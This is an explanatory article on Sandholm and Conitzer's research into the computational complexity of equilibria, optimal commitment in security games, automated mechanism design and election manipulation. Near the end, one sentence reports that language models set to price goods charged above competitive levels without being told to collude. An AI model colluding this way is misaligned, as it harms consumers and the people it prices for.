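# Tuomas Sandholm and Vincent Conitzer on automated mechanism design and computational social choice

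## What did Sandholm and Conitzer study together, and what does it mean to solve a game?

Tuomas Sandholm and Vincent Conitzer are computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University whose work combines computer science and economics. Conitzer came to the university in 2001 with a Harvard degree in applied mathematics and joined Sandholm's laboratory for electronic marketplaces. He completed his doctorate under Sandholm in 2006 with the dissertation *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*. According to his curriculum vitae, he then spent more than fifteen years at Duke University as a professor of computer science and economics and, from 2015, also of philosophy. In 2022 he returned to Carnegie Mellon to lead its new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. In Carnegie Mellon's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, Sandholm recalled "a wonderful time working with him back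 in the early 2000s".

In much of their joint work from those years, Sandholm and Conitzer studied how hard it is to compute good strategies and good rules. Economists had often proved that a best strategy or a best set of rules exists without giving a practical way to find it. Sandholm and Conitzer wanted a procedure for finding it and an account of how long that procedure would take. They studied this problem in playing games and in automated mechanism design, in which a computer searches for the rules that suit one particular setting. They also studied it in elections, where slow computation might even be welcome, since it could keep a voter from working out how to gain by lying about their preferences. Games come first here because the other two subjects are described in the same terms.

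### Games, linear programs and hard problems

In game theory, a game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A two-player game can be written as a table. In the table below, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, at the same time. Each cell shows the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

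| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The row player does better with Up than with Down whatever the column player does, getting 2 instead of 1 against Left and 4 instead of 3 against Right. The column player can work this out, expects Up, and picks Left, which gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so (Up, Left) is a Nash equilibrium, and the row player gets 2 in it.

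Some games have no equilibrium of this simple kind. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent can beat any move a player settles on. Players can instead use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each available move. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, but finding one can be hard.

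For rock-paper-scissors, a computer can find it with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and let v be the average payoff that the player can guarantee, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program maximises v subject to p − s ≥ v (the average payoff against rock), s − r ≥ v (against paper) and r − p ≥ v (against scissors). The three left-hand sides add up to zero, so v cannot exceed zero, and equal probabilities achieve v = 0. The same method works for any two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, trace it to John von Neumann's work in the 1920s, though nobody realised until the 1970s that linear programs have efficient algorithms.

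An algorithm is called efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possibility is usually not efficient. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With fifty variables there are already about a million billion assignments, but checking whether a given assignment works is quick. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

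To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers use a reduction, which is a fast procedure for translating a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. For example, a reduction might turn any formula into a game so that we can tell from the answer to a question about the game whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

### Which questions about equilibria are hard

A game may have several equilibria, some far better for everyone than others. Anyone who designs the rules of a game will want to know how good the best one is, or whether there is only one. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved that a whole series of such questions are NP-hard, even with two players in symmetric positions. They published the results in a 2003 conference paper of the same title and strengthened them in 2008 in *New Complexity Results about Nash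 Equilibria*. It is NP-hard to decide whether a game has

- an equilibrium whose total payoff is at least some number k;
- an equilibrium that gives every player, or one chosen player, at least k;
- an equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for one player without hurting another;
- an equilibrium in which a player sometimes uses a given strategy;
- more than one equilibrium.

A single reduction gives all of these results. The 2008 version starts from a formula with n variables, written as a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is an "or" of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. In the game, each player names a literal, a variable or a clause, or plays a fallback move f. If both players name literals and these do not contradict each other, each player gets n − 1. A player who names a variable gets n if the other names a literal of a different variable,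 and 0 if the other names a literal of the same variable. A player who names a clause gets n if the other names a literal outside the clause, and 0 if the other names a literal in it. If only one player plays f, that player gets n − 1 and the other gets 0. If both play f, each gets a tiny amount ε. The payoffs from the remaining combinations are too low to matter.

If a formula has a satisfying assignment and both players pick uniformly at random among the n literals that are true under it, each earns n − 1. A player who names a variable instead earns n with probability (n − 1)/n and nothing otherwise, which averages exactly n − 1. Naming a clause does no better, since every clause contains at least one of the true literals, so this is an equilibrium. But if the literals in play leave some clause false, a player can earn n every time by naming that clause, so the players are not in equilibrium.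 They are also not in equilibrium if one player never picks a literal of some variable, because the opponent then gains by naming that variable. The good equilibria therefore match the satisfying assignments one for one, and the only other equilibrium is the bad one where both play f.

Conitzer and Sandholm's example is the formula "(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)", which is true when the two variables have the same value. The resulting game has nine strategies for each player and three equilibria: one for "both true", one for "both false", and the fallback. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether such games have an equilibrium with total payoff 2(n − 1) could also quickly decide satisfiability. The number of equilibria is the number of satisfying assignments plus one, so counting equilibria also counts satisfying assignments, which complexity theorists believe is harder than deciding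 whether one exists.

Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel had proved several of these hardness results in 1989, some in weaker form, and Conitzer and Sandholm credit them item by item. The 2008 version adds that approximation is hard too. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, an algorithm that guaranteed even a thousandth of the best total payoff would have to distinguish games with a good equilibrium from games with only a bad one. The 2002 construction could not show this because it used negative payoffs that grew with the formula. Raising all payoffs enough to make them nonnegative leaves the totals for the good and bad equilibria proportionally close.

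None of this settles how hard it is to find just any equilibrium. In 2002 that question was open, and Conitzer and Sandholm quoted the complexity theorist Christos Papadimitriou, who had called it "a most fundamental computational problem whose complexity is wide open". NP-hardness is the wrong tool for it, because satisfiability is hard only because a formula may have no solution, and Nash's theorem guarantees that every game has an equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues instead used a class called PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, one is given the start of a path in a directed graph made up of paths and cycles, and has to find an end of a path. An end must exist, but the graph is too large to write out. They proved that finding an equilibrium, to within a small error, is as hard as any problem in PPAD when there are three or more players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player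 Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) extended the hardness result to two players, a case most people had expected to be easier. The evidence that the hardest PPAD problems are hard is somewhat weaker than the evidence for NP-hard ones. Researchers have tried for decades to find efficient algorithms for some of them, but PPAD lies between the efficiently solvable problems and NP, so its problems could turn out to be easy even if the NP-hard ones are not.

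Both kinds of hardness concern the worst case, so an algorithm can still be fast on many games that arise in practice. In 2005 Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Conitzer proposed one for two-player games. The regret of a strategy is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available against what the opponent is doing. In an equilibrium, every strategy has either zero probability or zero regret. They wrote this as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program plus some variables that must be 0 or 1. Each strategy has one such variable, which records which of the two conditions holds, and general-purpose software can search through the combinations. On a standard collection of test games, the method was faster than the classic Lemke-Howson algorithm but slower than a newer one that guesses which strategies the players use. On games built so that every equilibrium mixes a moderate number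 of strategies, it was much faster than the guessing algorithm but slower than Lemke-Howson. Its main advantage is flexibility rather than speed. A user can tell the program to maximise total payoff, and it will look for the best equilibrium, which is the NP-hard problem that the 2003 paper identified.

### Committing to a strategy first

Nash equilibrium describes players who choose simultaneously. Often, though, one player moves first, as when a firm announces its capacity or a police force patrols the same streets for months. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and responds. In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm studied how to compute the leader's best strategy in "Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to", which won the Influential Paper Award of the international foundation for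 research on multi-agent systems in 2022.

If the row player in the table above leads and commits to Down, the follower compares 0 for Left with 1 for Right and chooses Right, so she gets 3 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 2. Although Down gives her less than Up in both columns, committing to it helps her because it changes the follower's choice of column. This works only if he believes that she will not switch back to Up.

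She can do better by committing to a mixture. If she plays Up with probability p, the follower gets p on average from Left and 1 − p from Right, so he is willing to go Right as long as p is at most one half. Her average payoff when he goes Right is 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, so she wants the largest p at which he will still go Right. That is one half, which gives her 3.5. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, so this result depends on him breaking the tie in her favour. But if she sets p to 0.49, he strictly prefers Right and she still gets 3.49.

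The general method repeats this reasoning for each response the follower could make. For a response t, it finds the probabilities that maximise the leader's average payoff when the follower plays t, subject to the constraint that no other response gives the follower a higher average payoff. The objective and the constraints are linear in the leader's probabilities, so this is a linear program. Some of these programs have no solution, because no commitment makes t a best response for the follower. Among the others, the leader picks the solution that gives her the highest average payoff. In the table, the program for Right gives 3.5 and the program for Left gives 2 (she always plays Up), so she picks the solution for Right.

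Optimal commitment with two players is easy to compute, although equilibrium is not. In an equilibrium, both players' probabilities are unknown, and each player's average payoff contains products of these probabilities, which a linear program cannot handle. A follower who already knows the leader's mixture never needs to randomise, so there is only a short list of responses to consider and the products disappear. Commitment also removes the problem of choosing among equilibria, because the leader's choice determines the follower's response, except when there are ties.

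In the same paper, Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that finding the best mixture to commit to is NP-hard with three players. It is NP-hard even with two players if the leader does not know which of several types of follower she faces, where a type is the follower's private preferences over outcomes. The method becomes impractical with many types because it has to try every combination of their responses. A follower of known type with six possible responses requires six linear programs. If he may be any of three types, each of which could respond differently, there are 6³ = 216 combinations to try, and with ten types there are about 60 million.

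Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merged the separate programs for the easy case into one, whose variables are the probabilities of each pair of leader and follower strategies. The merged program gives an easy proof of von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that a leader who commits does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of strategies at random and tells each player privately which one to use, and neither can gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are the follower's constraints from the merged program plus matching constraints for the leader. Commitment removes the leader's constraints, and removing constraints cannot lower the leader's best achievable value.

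In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome. Such payments do not help her in the table above. To push p above one half, she would have to pay the follower at least 2p − 1 on average for going Right, and her own payoff would fall to 4 − p, which is less than 3.5.

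### Airport patrols, and opponents who do not play along

The best-known use of commitment is in security. Los Angeles International Airport has more inbound roads and terminals than its police can watch at once, and an attacker can study a fixed timetable before striking. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the system that the airport police began using on a trial basis in August 2007 to schedule road checkpoints, and that November to schedule dog patrols. In the checkpoint game, the police are the leader, and their strategies are the possible sets of roads to block. Each type of attacker picks one road to attack or stays away. The payoffs depend on the chance of catching an attacker on a given road and the damage an attack there would do. The system produces a set of probabilities that puts more checks where an attack would do more damage. Officers can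 override the schedule, and the software warns them if their changes disrupt the randomisation too much.

With several attacker types, this problem falls in the NP-hard case. ARMOR therefore uses a mixed-integer program called DOBSS instead of the 2006 algorithm, which solves one linear program per response and would first have to expand the game into the full list of combinations. DOBSS treats each type separately and still finds an exact optimum, and Pita and colleagues report exponential speed-ups over the older method. Conitzer and Sandholm contributed the formulation of the airport's problem and the knowledge of where it gets hard, more than the code. Attacks on any single airport are so rare that it is difficult to establish whether the schedules ever stopped one.

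The scheme assumes that the attacker watches the patrols, infers the probabilities and then picks his best target. If he doesn't watch, committing to a mixture can leave the leader worse off. In the table, a follower who has not seen the leader's even mixture will expect Up, as in the equilibrium, and go Left. The leader then averages 1.5, less than the 2 she would have had without committing.

Conitzer worked on the reply with a group that included Milind Tambe, one of the builders of ARMOR. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) studied games in which a defender spreads limited patrols over a set of targets and an attacker picks one. They assumed that a patrol able to cover some group of targets could also cover any part of that group. Under this condition, every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, so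 the defender can use the same schedule whether or not the attacker is watching. She also doesn't need to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because in these games any equilibrium strategy of hers is in equilibrium with any of his. The theorem doesn't cover the example in the table, which lacks this structure. The leader there commits to a move she would never make in a simultaneous game. The theorem is a good answer for a single attack on an airport road, but it fails in general once an attacker can hit several targets at a time.

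It does not protect against an attacker who watches and then chooses badly. If the follower in the table goes Left by mistake against the even mixture, the leader again gets 1.5. She can get some protection by lowering p below the point where the follower is indifferent. With p at 0.4, he earns 0.6 for going Right and only 0.4 for going Left, so a small misjudgement no longer makes him go Left, and she gives up just 0.1 of her payoff. How far she should lower p depends on how people actually err, which cannot be worked out from the payoffs in the table. ARMOR's several attacker types account for uncertainty about what the attacker wants and can do, but each type in the program still picks whatever is best for it.

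## How can a computer design the rules of an auction or a settlement?

The leader in a Stackelberg game commits to one strategy, while an auctioneer or arbitrator commits to a mechanism, a set of rules that sets the outcome for every possible report from the participants. Designing these rules is difficult because only the participants know their own preferences, and they will misstate them if doing so gets them a better outcome.

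Economists usually invented a mechanism and then proved that it worked across a broad class of settings. A famous example is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which gives the goods to the bidders who value them most and charges each winner for the loss their presence causes the other bidders. Bidders then have no reason to lie about their values. But the VCG auction maximises total value, which may not suit a seller who wants revenue, and it requires payments. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm proposed having a computer search for the best mechanism for one specific setting instead. Several theorems show that no mechanism can work well for all possible preferences, but a mechanism for one divorce settlement only has to work for the preferences that couple might have. However, the computer has to start again for every new setting.

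### The inputs and the linear program

The designer gives the computer a list of possible outcomes and, for each participant, a finite list of types with their probabilities. The designer also specifies how much each type values each outcome and what to maximise, such as total welfare or revenue. A mechanism is a table with one entry for every combination of reported types. The unknowns in each entry are the probability of each outcome and, if the designer allows payments, the amount each participant pays.

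Participation constraints ensure that nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out. In the strict version, this holds whatever the other participants' types are. In the looser version, it holds on average for a participant who knows only their own type. Truthfulness constraints ensure that nobody gains by misreporting their type. Dominant-strategy truthfulness requires this whatever the others report, while Bayes-Nash truthfulness requires it only on average, if the others are truthful.

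Suppose there are two participants, each of whom is "low" with probability 0.8 and "high" with probability 0.2. Let U(a, b) be the average payoff to a low participant who reports a when the other reports b. Bayes-Nash truthfulness requires, for this type,

0.8 U(low, low) + 0.2 U(low, high) ≥ 0.8 U(high, low) + 0.2 U(high, high).

Dominant-strategy truthfulness requires two separate inequalities, U(low, low) ≥ U(high, low) and U(low, high) ≥ U(high, high). Each U is a sum of the unknown probabilities, weighted by how much the low type values the outcomes, minus the unknown payment. The constraints are therefore linear. The average of the designer's objective is also linear, so the problem is a linear program.

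The designer can consider only truthful mechanisms without losing anything, because the best of them is as good as the best mechanism of any kind. This result is called the revelation principle. If participants would lie in some mechanism, the designer can add an interface that takes their true types and submits the lies they would have chosen. Nobody gains by deceiving the interface, and the results are the same as before.

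### Dividing a painting

In *Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of his dissertation, Conitzer works through an example in which a divorcing couple own a painting. An arbitrator can give it to the husband, give it to the wife, hang it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each party's type is low with probability 0.8 and high with probability 0.2, and each values the outcomes as follows.

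| | Gets it | Other gets it | Joint ownership | Burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 2 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| **High** | 100 | 0 | 50 | −10 |

An arbitrator who knew both types would give the painting to whoever cared more, for an average total welfare of 37.28. But the arbitrator has to rely on what the parties report. If the rules can't use payments or randomness and must make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, the best rule the computer finds is to ignore the reports and always give the painting to the husband (or always to the wife), for an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 21.6.

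If Bayes-Nash truthfulness is enough, the best deterministic mechanism is this one.

| | Husband reports low | Husband reports high |
|---|---|---|
| **Wife reports low** | Joint ownership | Husband gets it |
| **Wife reports high** | Wife gets it | Painting burned |

Average welfare rises to 32.48. Both parties would hate to see the painting burned, but the threat keeps a low party honest. A low husband who tells the truth gets joint ownership with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.8. If he claims to be high, he gets the painting with probability 0.8, but it is burned with probability 0.2, so he averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4. If two high reports led to joint ownership instead, lying would bring him an average of 1.8, so he would lie. A high husband also does better by telling the truth, averaging 78 rather than the 40 he would get by reporting low.

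The threat is stronger than it needs to be, since a low husband would be 1.2 worse off if he lied. A randomised mechanism can weaken it. When both report high, the computer's solution burns the painting with probability 0.45 and otherwise gives it to the husband. When both report low, the husband gets it with probability 0.57 and the wife with probability 0.43. Average welfare is now about 35.1. The burning probability is the lowest at which both low parties will still tell the truth. The husband gets better odds when both report low because he has more to gain from lying, since he might win the painting when both report high.

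Allowing payments improves the result further. If the wife reports high, she gets the painting and pays 2 for it; otherwise the husband gets it free. A low wife gains nothing by lying, and the husband's report doesn't affect the outcome. This mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful and averages 36.88, even counting the wife's payment as a loss. An arbitrator who wanted to maximize his own profit would again burn the painting, this time when both report low. He then has to pay each party 10 in compensation, but a high party can no longer get the painting cheaply by pretending to be low, and he earns 23.2 on average.

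### Why randomness makes the computer's task easier

A deterministic mechanism requires every probability to be 0 or 1, which turns the linear program into a mixed-integer program. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that finding the best deterministic mechanism without payments is NP-complete for both kinds of truthfulness, even with two participants and total welfare as the objective. In *Automated Mechanism Design for a Self-Interested Designer*, they later proved similar results for a single participant, including one for a designer who cares only about revenue.

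One of the proofs in the dissertation uses the independent-set problem, the problem of finding k points in a network such that no two of them are joined by a line. In the proof, a single participant has one possible type for each point, and all types are equally likely. Each type has its own prize, and the designer wants as many types as possible to receive theirs. A participant places no value on their own type's prize but values the prize of any neighbouring point at 1. Each type also has a consolation outcome that is worth 1 to that type and nothing to the others.

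If two neighbouring types both receive their own prizes, each would rather have the other's. Payments cannot fix this, because each would have to pay at least 1 more than the other. So the types that receive their own prizes must form an independent set, meaning that no two of them are neighbours. A computer that could quickly find the best deterministic mechanism could therefore also quickly find the largest independent set.

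With three points all joined to one another, only one of the three types can be certain to receive its prize. But the designer can give every type its own prize with probability one half and its consolation otherwise. Telling the truth and lying then both bring an average of one half, so no type gains by lying, and the designer's average score rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Because the linear program can use probabilities between 0 and 1, it avoids the search through combinations. For any fixed number of participants, it runs in polynomial time.

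### Auctions and a bridge

Sandholm and Conitzer tested the method with a commercial solver in 2003, in *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*. They began with one item and two bidders, each of whom values it at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability. To maximise revenue, the computer designed an auction that gives the item to the higher bidder but does not sell it if both bids are below 0.5. This is in effect the optimal auction that the economist Roger Myerson derived in 1981. The computer found it only for this case, whereas Myerson's formula covers any single-item sale.

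Finding the best auction for two items was an open problem. In their example, each of two bidders values each item at 1 or 2, and a bidder who values both at 2 gets a bonus of 2 for winning both. The computed auction never sells anything to a bidder who reports a value of 1 for both items, and it sometimes leaves items unsold, which lets it charge the other bidders more. It earns 3.9375 on average, and the dissertation gives 2.6875 for the VCG auction. (Adding up the sixteen combinations of types gives 2.625, which hardly changes the comparison.) The items are worth at most 4.375 to the bidders on average, so the computed auction earns 90% of the possible revenue.

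A third example shows that the best auction may need randomness. A lone bidder wants item A (probability 0.3), wants item B (0.3), or would take either (0.4). The first two types value their item at 1, and the flexible type values either item at 0.75. If the seller offers the flexible type item A for 0.75, a bidder who wants A will pose as flexible and pay 0.75 too, so the best deterministic rule earns 0.825 on average. The computer designed a rule that sells the flexible type a lottery for 0.75, with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of B. A bidder who wants only A gains nothing from this lottery, so he is still willing to pay 1 for A. Average revenue rises to 0.9, which refutes the conjecture that sellers of several items can ignore lotteries.

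The method can also get around an impossibility theorem. When people share the cost of a shared good such as a bridge, no mechanism can guarantee in every setting that they build it exactly when it is worth building, cover its cost, take part willingly and report truthfully. In the dissertation's example, a bridge costs 6, and one person values it at 1 or 10 and the other at 2 or 11. The computer found payments that achieve all four aims with Bayes-Nash truthfulness, but not with dominant-strategy truthfulness, where the bridge sometimes goes unbuilt even when it is worth its cost.

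### Size, probabilities and strange rules

The table of reports grows exponentially with the number of participants. With four types each, five participants can submit 1,024 combinations of reports, and each additional participant multiplies that number by four. The dissertation gives average solving times, in seconds, for random problems with five participants, four types and four outcomes.

| | Bayes-Nash | Dominant-strategy |
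|---|---|---|
| **Randomised** | 0.52 | 48.19 |
| **Deterministic** | 10.47 | 709.85 |

Even the easiest version took 33 seconds with seven participants and exceeded the 400-megabyte memory limit with eight. Conitzer replied that small problems can matter as much as large ones, since an auction of two Picassos may bring in as much as the sale of a million plane tickets. Today's much faster computers can handle only a few more participants. Sandholm and Conitzer each later searched within restricted families of mechanisms, which scales better but relies on a person to choose a good family. In *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021), Zhang and Conitzer extended the linear program to repeated dealings with one participant. The program can be solved efficiently for a fixed number of rounds, but with many rounds it is NP-hard even to get within a factor of about 7/8 of the best result.

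The linear program also needs a finite list of types, although a bidder's value for a painting could be any amount. The designer can round values to a grid, but this makes the program larger. *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) instead allows infinitely many types and searches a limited set of mechanisms, using software that computes how participants would respond. The mechanisms this search found were typically close to the best known ones or better.

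A more serious worry is that the designer may have the probabilities wrong. If so, a mechanism with dominant-strategy truthfulness performs worse on average but participants still tell the truth, while under Bayes-Nash truthfulness they may start to lie. In the deterministic painting mechanism, a low husband lies if he thinks the chance that his wife is high is below 1/11. The randomised mechanism has no such margin, and he lies if he puts that chance even slightly below 0.2. One response is to estimate the probabilities from data, or to choose mechanisms directly by their performance on past bids. *Machine Learning in Automated Mechanism Design for Pricing and Auctions*, a 2018 ICML tutorial, presents this approach.

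People may also refuse to accept what the computer produces. In *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms* (2003), Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer used the method to combine ratings, such as reviewers' scores for a conference paper. Simple averaging can be manipulated. For example, a reviewer who thinks a paper deserves a 3 and sees two 4s can bring the rounded average down to 3 by giving it a 1. The computed mechanisms prevented this, but some treated the two raters differently for no reason. In one, ratings of 4 and 5 produced a 4, while 5 and 4 produced a 5. Others relied on arbitrary-looking probabilities such as 0.9594. The guarantee of truthfulness also depended on exactly how much raters minded each point of difference, which nobody knows precisely.

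Some of these problems are easy to fix. Jameson and colleagues added symmetry as a constraint, which also shrinks the program, and added a measure of fairness to the objective. But they had no way to specify that the rule should be familiar to people. With three raters and a five-point scale, plain averaging did about as well as the computed mechanisms on welfare and fairness combined, even when one rater manipulated it. In one of their settings, though, the computed mechanism was the median, which is familiar and very hard to manipulate.

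### Where the revelation principle fails

The revelation principle assumes that participants can work out and report their whole type, and that the designer can process it. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) challenged both assumptions in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*. They described settings in which the best truthful mechanism requires the designer to solve an NP-hard problem. A mechanism that gives participants a reason to lie can shift this problem to one of them. The designer then does as well as under the best truthful mechanism if the participant solves the problem, and better if the participant fails. This criticism matters when there are too many types and outcomes to list, so it does not undermine the painting example, where the computer can list them all.

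The principle can also fail because some lies are impossible, for example when a job applicant cannot fake a degree certificate. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism is then NP-hard even with two outcomes, and that randomness no longer helps.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in all settings only if the designer assumes that participants will play the equilibrium the designer prefers. The deterministic painting mechanism shows the risk in this assumption. Suppose the wife always reports high and the husband always reports low, whatever their types, so she always gets the painting. This is also an equilibrium, because he cannot gain by reporting high, which would lead to the painting being burned, and she cannot gain by reporting low, which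 would mean sharing it. Average welfare in this equilibrium is 21.6, no better than if the arbitrator had ignored the reports.

### Learned mechanisms and readable ones

Curry et al. (2025), in a survey, note that many problems of interest would need an unreasonably large linear program. Since 2019 much of the work has used neural networks instead. In RegretNet, the best-known system, one network maps bids to allocations and another maps them to payments. Training raises revenue and penalises regret, the amount a bidder could gain by lying. This handles continuous values, but unlike the linear program, training does not check every possible lie, so the measured regret may be too low. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) addresses this problem. For some auctions, a mixed-integer program can check the trained network afterwards. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions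 to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), such checks took between 21 and 100 minutes for each of ten auctions.

A computed mechanism can also give people a conjecture to prove, as Conitzer and Sandholm suggested in 2002. Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025), in *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, studied a seller with n items and a buyer who wants only one of them. They ran RegretNet's method on two or three items, guessed the general rule from the results and proved it. If the buyer's values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best mechanism lets the buyer choose any item at a single price of (n + 1)^(−1/n), or about 0.58 for two items.

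At price p, the buyer walks away only if all n values are below p, which has probability pⁿ. Revenue is therefore p(1 − pⁿ), and calculus gives the best single price. It is harder to show that no lottery or set of different prices earns more. Hashimoto and colleagues proved this using duality. They set up a second optimisation problem in which every solution gives an upper bound on revenue, and found a solution whose bound equals what the single price earns. A single price remains optimal for some items with different distributions. For example, if the buyer values one item below x with probability x and the other with probability x³, the seller should still charge about 0.67 for either.

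A rule stored as a large table or a neural network is hard to understand. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) complain that the linear program may return a "giant inscrutable table of numbers". They have a language model write the allocation rule as a short program, score each program by simulated revenue, and ask the model to improve the best ones. A fixed piece of code ensures truthfulness, so the language model does not have to. In a single-item auction, truthfulness requires that a winning bidder would still win with a higher bid. Where a program breaks this condition, the code raises the winner's threshold until the condition holds, and then calculates the payments. This repair can reduce revenue, because a higher threshold leaves the item unsold more often, so the search favours programs that need little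 repair. In special cases the method rediscovered Myerson's auction.

Other researchers have since applied program search outside auctions. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), a language model proposes hospital policies as readable programs, and a simulation scores them against providers who adapt to the rules. This method can handle far messier settings than the 2002 linear program, but a good score shows only that the simulated providers found no way to exploit the policy.

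Language models are also becoming participants. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes an auction in which several models bid for influence over the next word of a shared text. It also reports that language models given the job of pricing goods charged more than the competitive level without being told to collude. The truthfulness constraints in the linear program would not prevent collusion, because they ensure only that no participant can gain by lying alone.

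## Can computational difficulty protect an election from manipulation?

A voting rule is also a mechanism, but it usually has to work without payments and for any preferences the voters might have. Suppose three voters choose among a, b and c. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. One voter ranks a first and another ranks b first. The third likes c best and a least. If she votes honestly, all three candidates tie and a wins. If she ranks b first, b wins, which she prefers to a. This example comes from Conitzer and Walsh's survey chapter, *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. They give several reasons to worry about such manipulation, including that well-informed voters gain influence over the rest and that a popular candidate can lose because everyone assumes she has no chance.

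Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable rule avoids the problem. Their theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from three or more candidates and accepts any preferences. Such a rule must have at least one of these properties:

- one fixed voter always gets her favourite;
- some candidate cannot win, however people vote;
- some voter can sometimes gain by lying.

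The first two are unacceptable in most elections, which leaves the third unless voters' preferences are restricted. If the candidates can be placed on a line from left to right, and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite in either direction, then electing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. But organisers cannot make people's preferences fit this pattern.

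In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that manipulation matters less if voters cannot work out how to do it. As Conitzer and Walsh recount, the three also found that manipulation is easy to compute under many rules. Under these rules, a voter who knows the other votes can rank the candidate she wants to elect first, then fill each lower place with any candidate who can go there without overtaking that one. If she reaches a place that no remaining candidate can fill this way, no ballot would elect her candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues found one rule that is NP-hard to manipulate, an obscure variant of the Copeland rule described below. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin showed that the single transferable vote (STV), a much better-known rule, is also NP-hard to manipulate.

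### Why the number of candidates matters

These proofs require the number of candidates to grow without limit. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm objected that most real elections have many voters but few candidates. A voter facing three candidates has only six possible rankings and can try them all. Even for STV with ten candidates, an algorithm they later published considers fewer than 123 cases. They were especially concerned about software that votes on people's behalf, because once an expert writes a manipulation program, anyone can copy it.

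The task is also easy for a coalition of voters with equal weights. Ten such voters ranking three candidates can combine their votes in only 3,003 different ways, because only the number of voters casting each ranking matters. If their votes have different weights, it also matters who casts which ranking, and there are about 60 million combinations. Each extra member multiplies that number by six. Weighted votes are common in shareholder meetings and in parliaments where parties vote as blocs.

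They then worked out with Jérôme Lang exactly how many candidates it takes to make a weighted coalition's problem NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but its solutions are quick to check. The table gives their results from *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, assuming that the coalition knows all the other votes.

| Rule | How the winner emerges | Making a chosen candidate win | Making a chosen candidate lose |
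|---|---|---|---|
| **Borda** | Last place earns 0 points, the next place up 1, and so on; most points wins | Hard from 3 | Easy |
| **Veto** | Fewest last places wins | Hard from 3 | Easy |
| **STV** | The candidate with the fewest first places drops out and those votes pass to the next choice, until one candidate remains | Hard from 3 | Hard from 3 |
| **Plurality with runoff** | The two candidates with the most first places meet in a second round | Hard from 3 | Hard from 3 |
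| **Copeland** | Candidates meet in pairs, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss | Hard from 4 | Easy |
| **Maximin** | Each candidate's score is their lowest vote in any pairwise contest; highest score wins | Hard from 4 | Easy |
| **Randomised cup** | A knockout tournament of pairwise contests, with a random draw after voting | Hard from 7 | Not classified |
| **Regular cup** | The same tournament, with the draw announced before voting | Easy | Easy |
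| **Plurality** | Most first places wins | Easy | Easy |

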